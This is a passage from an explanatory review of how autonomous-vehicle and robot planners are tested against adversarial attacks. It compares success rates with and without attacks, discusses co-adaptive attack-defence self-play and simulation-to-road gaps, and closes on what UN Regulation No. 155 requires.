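Without an attack, IGCARL's success rate did not drop, and it averaged 12.57 metres per second, compared with PPO's 13.05. CARRL's performance without an attack suffered much more. Under the weakest attack, though, plain SAC did slightly better than IGCARL, so the extra training helped only against stronger attacks.

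IGCARL and DARRL both did better when the limit on the attacker's changes rose from 0.03 to 0.05. The higher limit still allows every change the lower one does, so a fully adapted attacker would do at least as much harm under it. The attacks at 0.05 were therefore clearly not the worst case, and the 87.2% is not a worst-case success rate. The attacks at 0.03 or below may be close to the worst case.

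Results from separate papers are also hard to combine. DARRL completed 98.5% of its attack-free turns in this study but only 81.67% in Wei and colleagues' study, although the simulated junctions were nearly identical. Researchers testing a new planner therefore need to rerun the older planners alongside it rather than copy figures from earlier papers.

Benaharon, Zhang and colleagues (2026) let the attacker adapt much further in *Program-Level Adversarial Co-Adaptive Self-Play for Robotic Security*. AI coding agents wrote programs to attack and defend a simulated humanoid robot walking 3 metres. After each of eight rounds, both sides saw the opponent's code and revised their own. The defences were software around a fixed walking policy, not planners, but the test design would suit planners too.

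| Condition | Runs | Reached the goal |
|---|---|---|
| No attack, no defence | 8 | 8 |
| Defence only | 8 | 8 |
| Attack only | 40 | 10 |
| Attack and defence | 120 | 25 |

The defence did not visibly harm performance when there was no attack, although eight successes are still consistent with a failure rate of about 30%. But it gave little protection against the attacks that had stopped the undefended robot. The defended robot reached its goal in only 11 of 90 runs under those attacks.

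The other 30 defended runs used attacks that had failed against the undefended robot, and the robot still failed in 16 of them. Benaharon and colleagues ran each attack only once without the defence, so some of those attacks may have failed by luck. The attackers may also have learned to exploit the defence itself, as happened in a separate driving experiment. The defence in that experiment switched itself off if it detected competing commands. An attacker sent such commands on purpose, and the car crashed.

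The driving experiment included 40 runs with both an attack and a defence. Of these, 18 reached the goal, 16 ran out of time and 6 ended in a collision. There was also one initial run without an attack, but there were no runs with an attack and no defence, so it is impossible to calculate how many of the 18 successes were due to the defence.

Other recent tests leave similar gaps. *SafeCoop* (2025) evaluates cars that cooperate by exchanging messages in ordinary language, using 32 simulated scenarios under benign, attacked and defended conditions. Measuring how much the defence reduces performance when there is no attack would also require runs with the defence on and no attacker. Webb and colleagues included a spoofer in every run of their Remote ID test, so their results do not show how much using the planner reduces performance in honest traffic.

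### From simulation to the road

Simulation makes thousands of runs practical. Testing three planners with and without an attack, with 1,500 runs for each combination, takes 9,000 runs. At ten minutes per run, a real car would need 1,500 hours of driving, half of it under deliberate attack.

But a simulator can leave out the drawbacks of a defence. In *SafeCoop*, simulated time stops until every AI model has produced its output, so a slow defence never makes the car react late, as it could on a road. *Security of Foundation-Model-Powered Embodied Agents* notes that simulators also often idealise cameras, vehicle motion, communication delays and emergency stops.

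Tests on small physical vehicles reveal some of these problems. *Experimental Evaluation of Security Attacks on Self-Driving Car Platforms* (2026) tested attacks on such vehicles without any defences, partly because the heavier defences needed more computing power than the vehicles had. A planner that outperforms others in simulation may likewise need too much computing power to run on the vehicle.

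The survey proposes large simulated tests first, then tests with realistic sensor effects, and finally low-speed tests on a real robot, with soft targets and an independent emergency stop. *MetAdv* (2025) describes a platform that supports a similar progression, from software alone to real control hardware and then a physical vehicle.

The physical tests can measure the quantities that the simulation assumes, such as how far an attack moves the vehicle and how long each decision takes, instead of repeating the whole comparison. For the delivery robot in the corridor, the model gives an attacked move a 0.1 chance of ending in a fall. If trials on a mock-up showed a 0.2 chance of a fall and a 0.2 chance of staying put, the worst-case success probability would drop from 0.735 to 0.75² = 0.563. A few hundred attacked moves would be enough to detect an error of that size, without running thousands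 of complete deliveries.

### What vehicle cybersecurity rules require

UN Regulation No. 155 makes cybersecurity a condition of approval for new types of car, van, truck and bus in the countries that apply it. The manufacturer must have a certified system for managing cyber risks, assess the risks to each vehicle type, and test whether its security measures work before applying for approval. The approval authority also tests a sample of the measures. The threats listed in the regulation include false messages, such as false satellite positioning signals.

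The regulation therefore requires evidence that defences are effective, but it does not require a manufacturer to compare its planner with a standard one. It also sets no minimum success rate under attack, no limit on the performance lost when there is no attack, and no number of test runs. A manufacturer could submit a four-condition test as part of its evidence, or rely on tests showing that the vehicle rejects false messages before they reach the planner. The regulation does not cover delivery drones or small warehouse robots, the platforms closest to those in most of this research.
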